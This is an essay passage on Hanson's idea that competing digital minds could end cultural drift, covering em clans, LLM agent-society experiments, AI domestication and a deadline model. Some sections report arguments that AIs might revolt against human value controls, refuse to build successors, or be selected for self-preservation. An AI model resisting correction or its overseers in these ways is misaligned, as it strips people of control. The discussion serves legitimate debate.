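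Copying might help more than speed. In 1994 Hanson suggested that people who work well together could be copied together as "team families". A town of ten thousand could be copied in the same way, along with its friendships, rules and rankings. The table assumes that successful groups immediately fill every gap left by failed ones. Mae Enga clans couldn't do this because they had to raise children or absorb strangers, but a society of ems could fill the gaps in an afternoon if it had enough empty computers.

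### Profit and the culture of firms

Hanson described a more hopeful route in a later post on Overcoming Bias. He argued that capitalism could drive cultural evolution strongly enough to end drift, without societies having to collapse. Investors would pay for more of the minds, firms and practices that made money and stop paying for the rest.

His evidence comes from today's companies. In *Four Culture Fixes* he says that firms as a whole seem to keep improving even though the typical firm decays. Both can be true if better firms replace failing ones. For example, suppose ten firms have an average productivity of 100, and each loses 2 points a year as its habits get worse. If a firm at 80 closes and a newcomer at 110 replaces it, the average gains 3 points, which more than offsets the decay. Hanson thinks the parts of our behavior that are getting worse are those we don't let firms control.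 He would therefore allow profit-making governments on a large scale and let investors pay parents to raise children who will be profitable.

The post gives no figures for how fast firms improve or decay, and the pattern may exist because firms have taken over the activities where mistakes show up quickly. A firm with a bad product may find out within months, while a society with bad marriage customs may not find out for generations. If that is the explanation, giving firms control of marriage would not make mistakes in marriage customs show up any sooner.

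Digital minds do remove one obstacle to using profit this way. A reader of Hanson's post complained that companies push their employees to put work ahead of family, and that capitalist societies have very low birth rates. When an employee works evenings, her firm gets the extra work, but her society loses the children she might have had. A firm that wants more digital workers has to buy them, so it pays for the next generation with money its current workers earn.

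Whether profit could change shared norms depends on where the minds learn them. Human employees bring norms from their families, schools and films. A firm that ran its minds day and night could provide all of their friends, entertainment and ideas about status, which would make it a small society. Profit would then select among cultures directly. *Designing cultural multilevel selection research for sustainability science* notes that a group's survival and growth can depend on its economic gains, which would be almost literally true of such a firm.

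If firms instead rented workers from the same few clans, and those workers socialized across company lines, competition would improve the firms' methods but wouldn't change the workers' shared culture. Profits also don't reflect harm to outsiders. A misleading sales pitch might make money for every firm that adopts it while making customers distrust everyone. A society with honest salesmen might eventually outcompete this one, but that would again require more than one society.

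### The values Hanson expected in 1994

Hanson's 1994 essay argues that when wages first fell, selection would favor capable people who value life even when it is hard. The few original ems with the most extreme values of this kind would soon dominate. Change would then slow, limited by how fast people's values shift with age or adapt to harsh circumstances. Investors would speed up the early stage by looking for people with extreme and pliable values, who would be most likely to repay a loan. Hanson feared that somebody might also experiment with drugs or torture, restarting the same mind each time, but suspected that people vary enough to make this unnecessary.

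He expected evolution to favor, over many rounds of copying, whatever earned a lineage the greatest long-term return. Ems who were reluctant to copy themselves would lose out. Ems who made too many copies because they liked having them around would be more numerous for a while, but they would lose out too. He thought the desire for children would be the hardest value to change, since children would rarely be worth their cost when adult copies could offer new perspectives more cheaply.

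Attitudes to death would also change. Suppose a copy costs $10,000 and has a one in ten chance of earning $200,000, but otherwise runs out of money and loses its body. Many people would refuse to make such a copy, but a clan that made a thousand of them, with independent chances of success, would roughly double its money. Hanson expected the clans that spread to see such a death as not much worse than forgetting a drunken party.

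They would still avoid some risks. In a footnote, Hanson argues that evolution should favor roughly logarithmic values for returns in short independent periods. Suppose a clan stakes all its wealth on a bet that is equally likely to triple it or leave a tenth of it. The average result is a gain of 55 percent. But a clan that repeats the bet many times will win about as often as it loses, so its wealth will typically be multiplied by √(3 × 0.1), or about 0.55, per bet, a loss of almost half. A clan with logarithmic values would reject this bet but accept the thousand risky copies, because their individual failures mostly cancel out.

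Competition between clans could produce all these attitudes within a single society, and they might then become shared norms because most people had them. A population that isn't troubled by the deletion of a copy will probably write different laws about murder. But the attitude would have spread because it earned clans more, whether or not societies with such laws outlast their neighbors.

### Clans as superorganisms

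Some clans might become so unified that clan and culture were the same thing. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes groups of related ems whose members willingly sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Shulman made a similar argument about intelligent software in general in a January 2010 talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*.

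Shulman first argues that copying could make ems more productive. People work much better when rested and interested than when tired or bored. A clan could save an em at its best moment, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman estimates that this could increase output severalfold on jobs that take less than about an hour. A clan could also teach thousands of copies by different methods, keep the one that learned most, and use it as the template for the next generation. Both methods are easier to use if the copies don't object to being deleted.

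At subsistence, even a small advantage would be decisive. If a self-sacrificing clan gets three times as much done on a computer that rents for $2, it can afford to bid the rent up to nearly $6, which ems who refuse to be deleted can't pay. Shulman thinks enough suitable people already exist to start such clans. He cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned toward the view that a person survives when a machine destroys the body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Others might care about personal survival but accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers accept death.

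Deletion would also stop values from changing, because a clan could delete each copy before experience changed it and replace it with a fresh copy of the tested original. Selection would then act on whole clans, much as it acts on ant colonies rather than individual workers. A clan's culture would hardly drift, because it would change only when the clan adopted a new template.

Hanson answered in *Shulman On Superorgs* that successful species and organizations often achieve strong loyalty in small groups but much less in large ones. When parts of a large system adapt to different conditions, their values tend to diverge, and detecting and correcting this takes a lot of resources. Constant resetting would also throw away what copies learn on the job. There may be no way to merge the skills of a thousand specialized copies into one mind, and a template with good average performance across all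 tasks may be much worse at each than a specialist. He thought that property, contracts and trade could provide most of the benefits with fewer resources. An em could agree before its creation that its life would end when it could no longer pay for it.

Shulman and Hanson are closer in practice than this suggests, since Hanson also expects most em workers to be short-lived. They disagree about why a copy would accept its end. Shulman relies on devotion to the clan, and Hanson on an agreement made in advance. Hanson's objection about lost learning is convincing for work that takes months to master but matters less for short, standard tasks, so superorganisms might dominate some trades without taking over the economy. Whether Shulman or Hanson is right matters a lot for culture, because superorganisms could compete as separate cultures even while sharing a city, whereas clans held together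 by contracts could mix freely with others and end up with the same norms.

### How long a restart could last

Hanson expects even AIs to need deeper solutions to drift eventually, so poverty would not cure it permanently. Poverty could last as long as nobody restricted copying, but it would also encourage changes to the minds themselves. Shulman notes that if altering a mind makes it more productive but risks insanity or changed values, competition could force everyone to take that risk. Digital minds could then face both stronger selection and faster drift.

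Competition between societies could also end because one of them won. In Shulman's war example, a surprise attack would destroy an enemy completely, but the enemy's retaliation would kill 90 percent of the attackers. People who care about their own survival would not attack, but a superorganism could treat the loss as routine and refill its ranks using captured hardware. Clans might also agree to avoid such wars by forming joint inspection teams and regularly resetting the teams' members so that they stayed loyal and kept no secrets. Either way, the result could be what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world with a single decision-making power at the highest level.

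Vallinder describes how advanced AI could then preserve one set of values indefinitely. Today values change partly because states compete, leaders die, new technology favors new habits, and soldiers sometimes refuse orders. A world government run by loyal software might face none of these sources of change. That would stop drift but also selection, and Vallinder warns that values suited to present conditions may not suit later ones.

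The profit route also depends on customs. Investors can reward good firms only where courts enforce contracts, governments leave profits alone and large firms cannot ban small ones. Those rules are group-level culture. If all digital minds lived under one legal system, competition between firms would not reveal that the system was getting worse until the damage was widespread.

Selection might favor concern for the distant future, which could help. Vallinder reports a 2018 argument by Hanson that, as long-term planning becomes easier, those who care about the distant future will gain influence over it and eventually dominate. The 1994 essay likewise predicts that the most successful lineages will maximize their long-term returns. Such minds might notice drift and spend resources to correct it, which could be the deeper solution Hanson has in mind. The evidence is thin, however. Vallinder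 cites research linking patience to higher national income, but saving for a clan's future is easier than spending resources to repair norms when rival clans would benefit equally.

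## Whether digital minds would form cultures of their own

Even harsh competition between societies of digital minds would not change their norms if every society had the same ones. In the example of the contract lawyers, the long courtesies became less common only because a second society did without them. Hanson's idea depends on there being many societies with different norms, and he is not sure that digital minds would form them.

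### Hanson's estimate of variety

In a July 2024 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson expected two trends besides cheap communication to push digital minds toward one world culture. Minds would specialize more narrowly, so each would depend on more strangers, and more minds would crowd into cities.

He named only one source of new variety, the transition itself, because an em society would face questions that no human society has had to settle, such as whether a copied woman's husband is married to both versions of her, or whether a firm may delete a copy that has finished its work. Different groups might answer differently, and their answers could lead to different cultures. But the transition would happen only once, and trade and conversation could then gradually reduce the differences unless something kept the groups apart.

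Distance might help ems form separate cultures. A signal needs at least 0.13 seconds to reach the far side of the Earth and return. An em running a thousand times faster than a human would experience this as a wait of more than two minutes, so it would probably prefer to chat with ems in its own city. This is a weak barrier compared with the weeks a villager in 1700 might have waited for a letter, but an em running a million times faster than a human would wait a day and a half. In *Nature, Culture, Or Law?*, Hanson expects settlements around different stars to eventually bring more variety.

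He expected digital minds to change their cultures from within at roughly our natural rate. He is less consistent about whether they would restore cultural variety. In the interview, he said AI descendants could plausibly fix only selection pressure, but in *Nature, Culture, Or Law?* he writes that poor AIs or ems may also revive enough variety, provided they break free of human cultural dominance.

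### Few originals and few models

Copying makes it harder for digital minds to form cultures of their own, because they start with the language, manners and morals of the people they were copied from. If most of the thousand or so people copied were successful professionals from rich countries, their copies would bring much the same elite culture that Hanson believes is drifting.

A few originals could still give rise to many cultures. Copies of one woman could settle in ten towns with different laws and come to disagree about what deserves respect. Having few originals would limit the variety that ems start with, and perhaps the range of customs they find attractive, but most differences between human cultures come from upbringing and experience.

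Human-level AIs could be more uniform, because a few companies might train most of them. Competition between those companies would add variety only if their models differed. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 language models and collected 50 answers per request from each. They converted each answer into numbers representing its meaning, then measured how similar the answers were, with 1 as the maximum. In 79 percent of cases, a model's answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When the researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most answers compared it to a river.

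These scores are hard to interpret, because two answers to the same request will resemble each other even if their ideas differ. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that 20 to 32 percent of pairs that answered the same request with different ideas still scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study passed that mark two to three times as often, so sharing a request doesn't explain all of the similarity. Nobody has collected human answers to the same requests, and those might also resemble each other.

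Schaeffer and colleagues also found that time drew some of the least varied answers of the twelve topics they tried. Of the 750 metaphors for time they gathered from 15 newer models, 80.5 percent mentioned a river, but the rest included sculptors, pickpockets and glaciers. Changing the prompt alone made answers more varied.

This kind of variety resembles the mix of Adas and Bens, although a metaphor is not a social norm. When every society had the same mix, selection had no differences between societies to act on. For such differences to arise, separate groups would have to develop different habits from the same starting material.

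### Conventions that nobody chose

Groups of identical agents can develop shared habits without a leader. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran groups of 24 agents, all using the same language model. They repeatedly paired agents at random and had each pick a letter from a list of ten. Both agents gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its last five rounds and was not told that it belonged to a group.

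Each group nevertheless settled on one letter. With three of the four models tested, groups agreed within about 15 rounds, and with the fourth they took longer. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups that chose from all 26 letters.

Any letter would have served equally well, yet some won far more often than others, so isolating groups may not be enough to give Hanson the variety he wants. With the whole alphabet available, groups always settled on A, which single agents already preferred. Other preferences appeared only after agents interacted. When agents using one of the Llama models had to choose between Q and M, they had no clear favorite at first, but by their third round they picked M 56 percent of the time, and later rounds strengthened its lead.

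A shared bias of this kind reduces the differences between societies. If two isolated societies each pick Q or M with equal probability, they choose different letters half the time. If each has a 90 percent chance of picking M, they differ only 18 percent of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). Digital minds copied from one model could therefore form many separate societies with similar customs in most of them.

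Ashery and colleagues also tested how easily a settled convention could change by adding agents who always used a different letter. In one model, a committed group of 2 percent was enough to convert everyone else, while another model required 67 percent. A third model abandoned its less favored letter even without such agents. A comparable experiment with people found a threshold of about 25 percent. This makes Hanson's guess about rates of internal change look doubtful for AIs, whose conventions might be much harder or much easier to change than ours, depending on the model.

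Agreeing on letters is an easy case, because agents have no reason except habit to resist the group's choice. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) argues that social norms rest on shared expectations, which researchers must make observable. Agents may act alike because each expects the others to disapprove of anything else, or just because they had the same training. Only the first kind of shared behavior would be a norm that a society could pass on and its rivals might lack.

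### Generations, bankruptcy and death

Earlier work had shown that societies built from the same model can turn out differently. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had 12 agents play a game in which one agent could give resources to another, which received double the amount. Everyone gained if all were generous, but each agent did better by keeping its own resources and accepting gifts. Before giving, an agent could see how its partner had recently treated others. After 12 rounds, the richest half survived, and six newcomers wrote their own strategies after reading the survivors' advice. Each run lasted ten generations.

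The results depended on the model and on chance. Agents using GPT-4o became slightly less generous in all five runs. Agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to cooperate in three runs and failed in two. In the successful runs, the first generation gave away 50, 53 and 54 percent of its resources on average, compared with 44 and 47 percent in the failed runs. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a society develops mutual distrust if its initial generosity is below some threshold.

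This is the most encouraging result for Hanson, because small accidents at the start led to lasting differences between societies in a trait that affects how rich they become. If the five Claude societies had competed for the same computers, the generous ones should have won. But the experiment kept them apart, so it tested only competition within each society. It also doesn't show that selection caused the changes, since newcomers may simply have tended to rewrite advice to be more generous or more selfish.

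*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, October 2026) separates these two causes. The researchers gave 20 agents the same arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their written instructions. Each began with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. Agents paid a fine of 500 for each mistake in one market, and one unit for each token, or word fragment, they wrote in the other. The researchers replaced bankrupt agents with new ones, whose instructions were altered copies of a top earner's. In a third, neutral version, they removed two agents at random each round and copied others at random.

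| | Fines for mistakes | Charges per token | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, first round | 37% | 37% | 38% |
| Correct answers, last round | 94% | 10% | 67% |
| Founding lineages left, out of 20 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Share of agents from the largest lineage | 47% | 93% | 32% |

The agents never learned the rules or how well they did, so they could not have planned any of this. Agents in the second market had copied instructions such as "Silence is mandatory", and those who wrote less also made more mistakes. In eight of its ten runs, every agent alive at the end descended from a single founder. The market lost about two agents a round, the same as the neutral version, so its greater loss of lineages probably came from selection rather than turnover.

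Poverty in this experiment quickly destroyed variety within each population. It did not create variety between populations either, because societies became similar unless they faced different rules. All ten markets that charged for tokens ended up less accurate than any of the ten that fined mistakes. Hanson would need digital minds to live under varied conditions or to find several ways of succeeding under the same conditions, and arithmetic offers few such ways.

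*TerraLingua* (2026), from researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, describes a richer world in which agents search a grid for food. They can share energy, steal it or use it to produce offspring, who inherit a slightly altered version of the parent's personality. Agents die when they run out of energy or after 100 time steps. They can also leave written notes, which others can read and revise even after the writer dies.

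The researchers ran each set of conditions five times, for up to 3,000 steps per run. Agents developed shared plans, divided up work and tried to govern one another. In one run, some agents wrote notes that ordered everyone to report to a command hub and threatened those who refused. Others responded with manifestos for free collaboration, and a later note threatened to destroy unauthorized collaborations. Outcomes differed between runs, and the researchers could trace some of the differences to particular inventions.

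Of these experiments, this one comes closest to rival cultures among mortal, reproducing minds. But theft and violence were rare, which the researchers attribute to the underlying model's cooperative training. They also used other AI models to label the agents' behavior, and those models may have labeled too much in the notes as evidence of governments and norms.

### Groups that talk among themselves

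It is less certain whether a group of agents keeps producing new ideas. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) reports that the range of meanings shrinks when models keep responding to one another's output, even though the models do not change. The researchers found this very difficult to prevent and recommend regularly bringing in new data and perspectives. In *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, Jones and Hauert (2026) expected that their agents might also fall into repetition. They gave groups of three agents a shared store of steadily decaying text as their only memory between turns. The agents learned to maintain the store and filled it with increasingly elaborate stories. Both results could be right, since a group can develop one theme in great detail while ignoring most others.

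How diverse a group's ideas remain seems to depend heavily on who talks to whom. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) attributes the loss of ideas in groups to the pattern of interaction rather than to how faithfully agents play their assigned characters. Vallinder and Hughes similarly cite an experiment in which stories became more alike as networks grew denser. If this carries over to digital minds, scanning more varied people would achieve little as long as their copies all joined the same conversation.

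Language could keep groups apart. In *GlossoGen* (2026), agents invented varied new languages and could pass some of them on to agents that could not construct one alone. A community with its own language might keep its customs longer, as many did in New Guinea. But digital minds could probably learn or translate a neighbor's language quickly if trade made it worthwhile.

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026, offers evidence on a larger scale. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports that the site has more than two million registered agents. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,000 of them for a month and found that communities converged on their own norms and enforced them, even against members of other communities.

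Others question how social this was. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) suggests that the posts may only superficially imitate human online behavior, without sustained exchange. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) finds many statistical patterns in the site's first eight months that also appear in human communities, but acknowledges disputes about which accounts are really agents and how far humans are involved. Language models learn from text that includes many human forums, so they could appear to have local norms without having developed any.

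### What the experiments leave out

None of these agents owned anything outside a simulation or paid for the computer it ran on. In most of the experiments, the researchers' program decided who reproduced. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) models a more realistic arrangement, in which human users imitate the most successful choice of assistant and instructions, but the agents still do not copy themselves. The underlying model never changed during a run, so agents could pass on instructions, advice and notes, but not learning stored in the model itself.

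The largest gap is that no experiment made whole societies compete. A suitable test would start with many societies like those of Vallinder and Hughes, let richer societies replace poorer ones, and check whether generous norms spread faster than they decayed. At about $10 per ten-generation run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a hundred such societies would have cost roughly $1,000.

The experiments provide even less evidence about ems. An em would have a human's memory, loyalties and capacity to learn, and humans have formed thousands of different cultures, so isolated em towns would probably come to differ as human towns do. The main doubt about ems is whether anyone would leave them isolated long enough for that to happen.

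### Between love and fear

People would also have to permit new cultures. In his Overcoming Bias post about an AI solution to drift, Hanson hopes for a "sweet spot" where people neither love AIs enough to shield them from the market nor fear them enough to bind them to human values. If people shielded AIs from the market, the AIs might form free and varied cultures, but bad customs would do them little harm. AIs tightly bound to human values might be poor, but they would have no new values for competition to select among.

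Protection and restriction could happen at once, since the same voter might want to protect the AI that keeps her father company and restrict the AIs that run a power station. If so, some digital minds would be rich and free and others poor and obedient, but few would be both poor and free.

Even if the public were indifferent, digital minds might not form cultures of their own, because their owners have reasons to control what they value. A company that rents out an AI bookkeeper wants it to please clients, not to experiment with new ideas about what earns respect. Owners would profit from cultural freedom only where freer minds did better work, or where monitoring them cost more than it was worth. Elsewhere, capitalism might just produce many minds with the values that customers already like.

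### The case for keeping control

Many people who want to bind AI values agree with Hanson that free competition would change what AIs want. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, warned that unless people program advanced AIs correctly, natural selection will favor those that put their own survival first. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich quote him and distinguish this kind of blind selection from domestication.

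An article on the site Human Progress uses dogs to explain the difference. Breeders do not breed from dogs that attack people, so generations of selection have made most dogs friendly to humans. An animal is domesticated when humans control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, because most roam freely.

AI developers are now in the position of breeders. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* argues that people still set the tests and control reproduction at each stage, even when developers use evolutionary methods. He was responding to the scientists Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, who warn that AIs could begin to evolve in open environments without human control. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) takes the threat seriously but judges it more distant than the three scientists do. Boudry and Friederich agree that AIs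 that reproduced and competed without supervision could be a grave danger to human societies. On this view, control over copying allows humans to keep AIs friendly, and giving it up would be reckless.

Hanson's proposal is close to what they fear, though not identical. If human investors paid for every copy, they would control reproduction, and digital minds would count as domesticated. But selecting only for money can have side effects. The market of Pilgrim and colleagues charged only for tokens, yet the surviving agents had also become bad at arithmetic. Investors who selected minds for profit alone could likewise change the minds' values without intending to. Anyone who wants AIs to keep particular values would have to test for those values directly or find some other way to keep them from changing.

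### Hanson's reply

Hanson answers that such strict control looks like slavery. Humans teach their young children and then let them change the culture as adults, until each generation's influence outweighs that of its ancestors. He would give digital minds similar freedom, letting them change their values about as much as humans would have without them, even if they get there much sooner because they live faster.

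He also argues that if digital minds had to share human values, they would follow human culture as it changed, and the whole civilization would keep drifting until the digital minds revolted. He thinks a revolt could go badly for humans, and he considers the lost chance to fix culture a neglected downside of AI safety efforts.

The charge of slavery is strongest for ems, who would start with the wishes of the people they were copied from. It is less clear for AIs, since somebody has to choose how to train them. One of Hanson's readers imagined a person who happened to want nothing more than to clean houses for very low pay, and said that letting him do it would not be slavery. The reader was less sure that it would be right to create such a person deliberately. An AI that has never had other values has none to recover, but it could still be free to revise those it was given. Hanson's argument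 about children supports that freedom.

Human control of digital minds could prolong cultural drift, depending on what it ties them to. A law that made them follow current human opinion would pass our drift on to them. A permanent list of values would stop drift in those values but also prevent useful change. A short list of rules, such as obeying courts and not attacking people, might leave societies free to differ about marriage, status, work and the deletion of copies. Dogs, for example, have become extremely varied under human control. Hanson does not say how many such limits would defeat his proposal, but a few might do it little harm.

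Digital minds might also choose to fix the values of their successors. A reader on Overcoming Bias pointed out that if aligning an AI is hard, the first superhuman AI will have the same problem, and may refuse to build an improved version of itself if it cannot secure that version's goals. Minds that succeeded would drift more slowly and produce fewer new cultures, even if humans had left them entirely free.

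### The law

The American states that have addressed AI personhood have rejected it. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to artificial intelligence, animals and inanimate objects. Utah passed a similar law in 2024. It is unclear whether a court would apply either law to an em, whose family might insist that she is a person.

These laws would make independence difficult for digital minds, though they do not dictate an AI's values. Without legal personhood, a mind cannot borrow money in its own name, own the computer it runs on, or sue an owner who resets it. The copied lawyer who repaid a loan out of her wages would need a human or a company to sign for it. Companies are legal persons, so a firm run by digital minds could own their hardware and give them some practical freedom, as long as its shareholders agreed.

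AI companies' promises mostly concern danger rather than culture. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies voluntarily promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its severe risks below set limits. They did not address whether AIs might one day choose their own customs. A company could keep this promise and still own millions of poor digital minds, retraining any group whose customs it disliked.

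## Timing, likelihood and the order of events

Even if owners, voters and courts let digital minds choose their own customs, the minds might arrive too late to matter. Hanson expects falling birth rates to shrink the world economy and nearly halt innovation, perhaps before anyone has finished inventing digital minds.

### Before the decline, not after it

In Hanson's account, digital minds have to arrive while our civilization still has enough people and money to invent them. Their cultures then outgrow and displace present-day culture, which does not have to collapse first.

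The Amish and similar groups take over only if digital minds come too late. In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, Hanson says that, like most economists, he used to expect rapid growth in a closely connected world. He now expects several centuries of economic decline, with an innovation pause beginning in about forty years. World population would fall, then rise again through the growth of insular, fertile groups such as the Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews). Hanson says these groups have long doubled every two decades. Groups lose a lot by refusing new technology when their neighbors grow richer every decade, but they lose little once there is hardly any new technology to refuse. He thinks the civilization these groups built might eventually become rich and peaceful too, and then start to drift as ours has.

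AI could also arrive in time and remain under tight human control. In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, Hanson notes that cheap enough human-level AI would keep the economy growing and innovating, with machines replacing the missing people. Obedient machines with no culture of their own could do this as well as free ones. Human culture would keep drifting, but innovation would not pause. People could still decide to free the machines a century later, so the deadline applies to inventing digital minds, not to freeing them.

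### Deriving the deadline

Hanson assumes that the world innovates at a rate roughly proportional to the size of its economy, so total output over a period measures how much innovation it yields. In his simplified model, the economy doubles every D years until some date, then halves every H years forever. Each H-year period of the decline produces half as much as the one before, so the decline's total output is finite even though it never ends. Hanson asks how many more years of growth at the old rate would have produced the same total.

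Let output at the moment of the switch be Y₀ a year. Then:

- the endless decline produces Y₀ × H / ln 2;
- T more years of growth produce Y₀ × D × (2^(T/D) − 1) / ln 2.

The two are equal when 2^(T/D) = 1 + H/D, which gives:

T = D × log₂(1 + H/D)

For example, if the economy had been doubling every 20 years and then halved every 60, 1 + H/D would be 4, or two doublings, so the entire decline would yield 40 years' worth of innovation.

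Hanson uses a doubling time of 23.9 years, the average since 1980. He treats population decline as a rough guide to economic decline, assumes a generation lasts 30 years, and puts the switch 30 years from now.

| Births per woman (Hanson's figures) | Halving time | Innovation after the switch | Innovation from now on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 30 years | 28 years' worth | 58 years' worth |
| 1.48 | 60 years | 43 years' worth | 73 years' worth |
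| 1.68 | 120 years | 62 years' worth | 92 years' worth |

The middle row corresponds to about 2097. Its figure of 1.68 births per woman looks like an error. The other two rows imply that a population needs 2.1 births per woman to replace itself, so a halving time of 120 years requires about 1.77. At 1.68, the population would halve in about 93 years, leaving 85 years' worth of innovation.

Hanson warns that these are not literal years. The last few years' worth would take an extremely long time, because a shrinking economy produces them ever more slowly. The same model, with the middle row's numbers, shows when a technology would arrive if it still needed a given amount of progress:

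| Progress still needed, at the old rate | Years until it arrives |
|---|---|
| 30 years' worth | 30 |
| 40 years' worth | 42 |
| 50 years' worth | 63 |
| 60 years' worth | 100 |
| 70 years' worth | 208 |
| 74 years' worth | never |

Hanson complains that policies to slow AI down make the deadline harder to meet. How much harder depends on how close human-level AI is. A pause that prevented ten years' worth of progress would hardly matter if human-level AI were only 20 years of progress away, but would delay it by more than a century if it were 60 years of progress away.

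### How firm the deadline is

The date of the switch matters most. Hanson expects population to peak in about thirty years and concedes that it may peak later, but he doubts that any such change could push the answer past a century. If the peak came in sixty years, the three totals would be 88, 103 and 122 years' worth, two of which exceed a century.

The economy may also keep growing after population peaks. If output per person were still rising by 1.5 percent a year when population began to fall by 1.2 percent, total output would keep rising slowly. Hanson allows for this, but he expects a shrinking economy to eventually fall faster than its population, as it loses the advantages of large scale. He also mentions two reasons innovation might slow sooner than his formula implies. Young people innovate more, and there will be fewer of them. Innovation is probably lower in Africa, the last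 region with high fertility.

He does not know how low fertility will go. He gives the median national fertility rate as 2.0, with South Korea and Hong Kong below 0.8. The formula assumes that fertility stays low forever, which contradicts his forecast that high-fertility groups will take over. This contradiction has a limited effect because three-quarters of the output in an endless decline comes in the first two halvings, which take 120 years in the middle row.

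The assumption that innovation follows output is harder to check. One reader thought that causation had mostly run the other way in history, with innovation making population growth possible. He suggested that a world with a tenth of today's population but much better institutions might innovate more than ours does. Hanson answers that firms and governments have long tried to promote innovation locally, without much success. Under the formula, doubling the innovation from each dollar of output after the switch would have the same effect as doubling the halving time, and would raise total innovation from 73 years' worth to 92. A tenfold improvement would raise it to 142.

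Another reader offered the Black Death as a counterexample, since Europe lost half its people and then had the Renaissance. This single case shows that a smaller population does not have to stagnate, at least for a while. But the survivors inherited the land and tools of the dead, and Hanson is talking about a population that keeps shrinking for centuries.

A third reader questioned whether a slowdown would be bad at all. If a demon made everything in the universe run at half speed, nobody would lose anything, even though discoveries would come half as often by the demon's clock. Similarly, a smaller population makes fewer discoveries per year, but fewer people live through each year. This is a reasonable point about welfare, but it doesn't remove the deadline, because the Amish would not slow down along with everybody else.

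### Two clocks

We can estimate how long the Amish route would take from Hanson's growth rate and some invented starting numbers. Suppose insular groups have one million members today and double every 20 years, while the rest of the world grows to ten billion in 30 years and then halves every 60. The two populations would be equal after about 207 years, at 1.3 billion each. In the table above, a technology that needs 70 years' worth of progress arrives at almost exactly that time.

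However, ten doublings is a long extrapolation. One of Hanson's readers pointed out that most Amish no longer farm and depend on the surrounding industrial economy for modern food and trade. If that economy shrinks, their growth may slow. At one doubling every 30 years, the populations would take about 276 years to become equal.

These groups must also keep their children in the community. Hanson says it is easy to start a strange new one but very hard to stop its next generation from mixing with the outside world. The Amish have managed this so far while remaining small. A group of several hundred million would need its own engineers, doctors and politicians, and it is unclear whether it could stay insular while training them. The Amish route might therefore take longer than Hanson suggests, which would give slow innovators more time.

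### The state of brain emulation

Researchers have not yet produced a faithful emulation of a worm, let alone a person. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the problem. The work consists of recording what neurons do in a living brain, mapping how they connect in a dead one, and building a working model from both.

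The report distinguishes an emulation, which reproduces the processes inside a brain, from a simulation, which may only reproduce their results. A language model trained on a woman's diary might imitate her style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory she never wrote down, it would probably invent one. An emulation would either have the memory or say that it was missing. Hanson's copied lawyer has to be an emulation because clients pay for everything she knows, not just for how she writes.

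Mapping has advanced furthest. In September 2026 researchers published a complete wiring map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, which *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes as the largest brain map to date. It covers 166,700 neurons (UKRI, *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*), and reconstructing it took the equivalent of 44 years of human labor (MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology, *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*). A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so mapping one with the same labor per neuron would take about 23 million years of work.

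Much of this labor goes into checking the computer's tracing of each neuron, and software is taking over that work. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons, the physician who led the 2025 report, describes a Google tool that cuts the checking about eightyfold. He says mapping cost $16,500 per neuron for the first worm, whose map was published in 1986, and costs about $100 per neuron for small animals today. Mapping a human brain for a billion dollars would require a cost of one cent per neuron. At the average pace since 1986, costs would take almost seventy more years to fall that far, uncomfortably close to Hanson's deadline. Schons expects faster progress because he thinks the checking will soon be almost fully automatic.

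Recording is further behind. According to the web summary of *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the best recordings capture about half the neurons of a worm and about 80 percent of the brain of a larval zebrafish. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to the connections between neurons is one cubic millimeter, or 0.00007 percent of a whole brain.

Hanson's 1994 method works from a dead brain, so it avoids recording a living one. Researchers would instead have to infer how each neuron behaves from its structure and chemistry, which Zanichelli and colleagues call an unsolved challenge. Researchers also don't know which details matter, since hormones, supporting cells and particular proteins may all be necessary.

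Large brain models already exist, but size is a poor measure of progress toward copying a mind. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors. Schons explains that they had to guess the wiring from a brain scan about a million times too coarse to show a single cell, and that the model ran at 1/120 of natural speed. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* describes a newer model of the mouse cortex with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion connections. The model is useful for studying how seizures spread, but nobody expects it to contain a particular mouse's memories.

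### The fly that nobody uploaded

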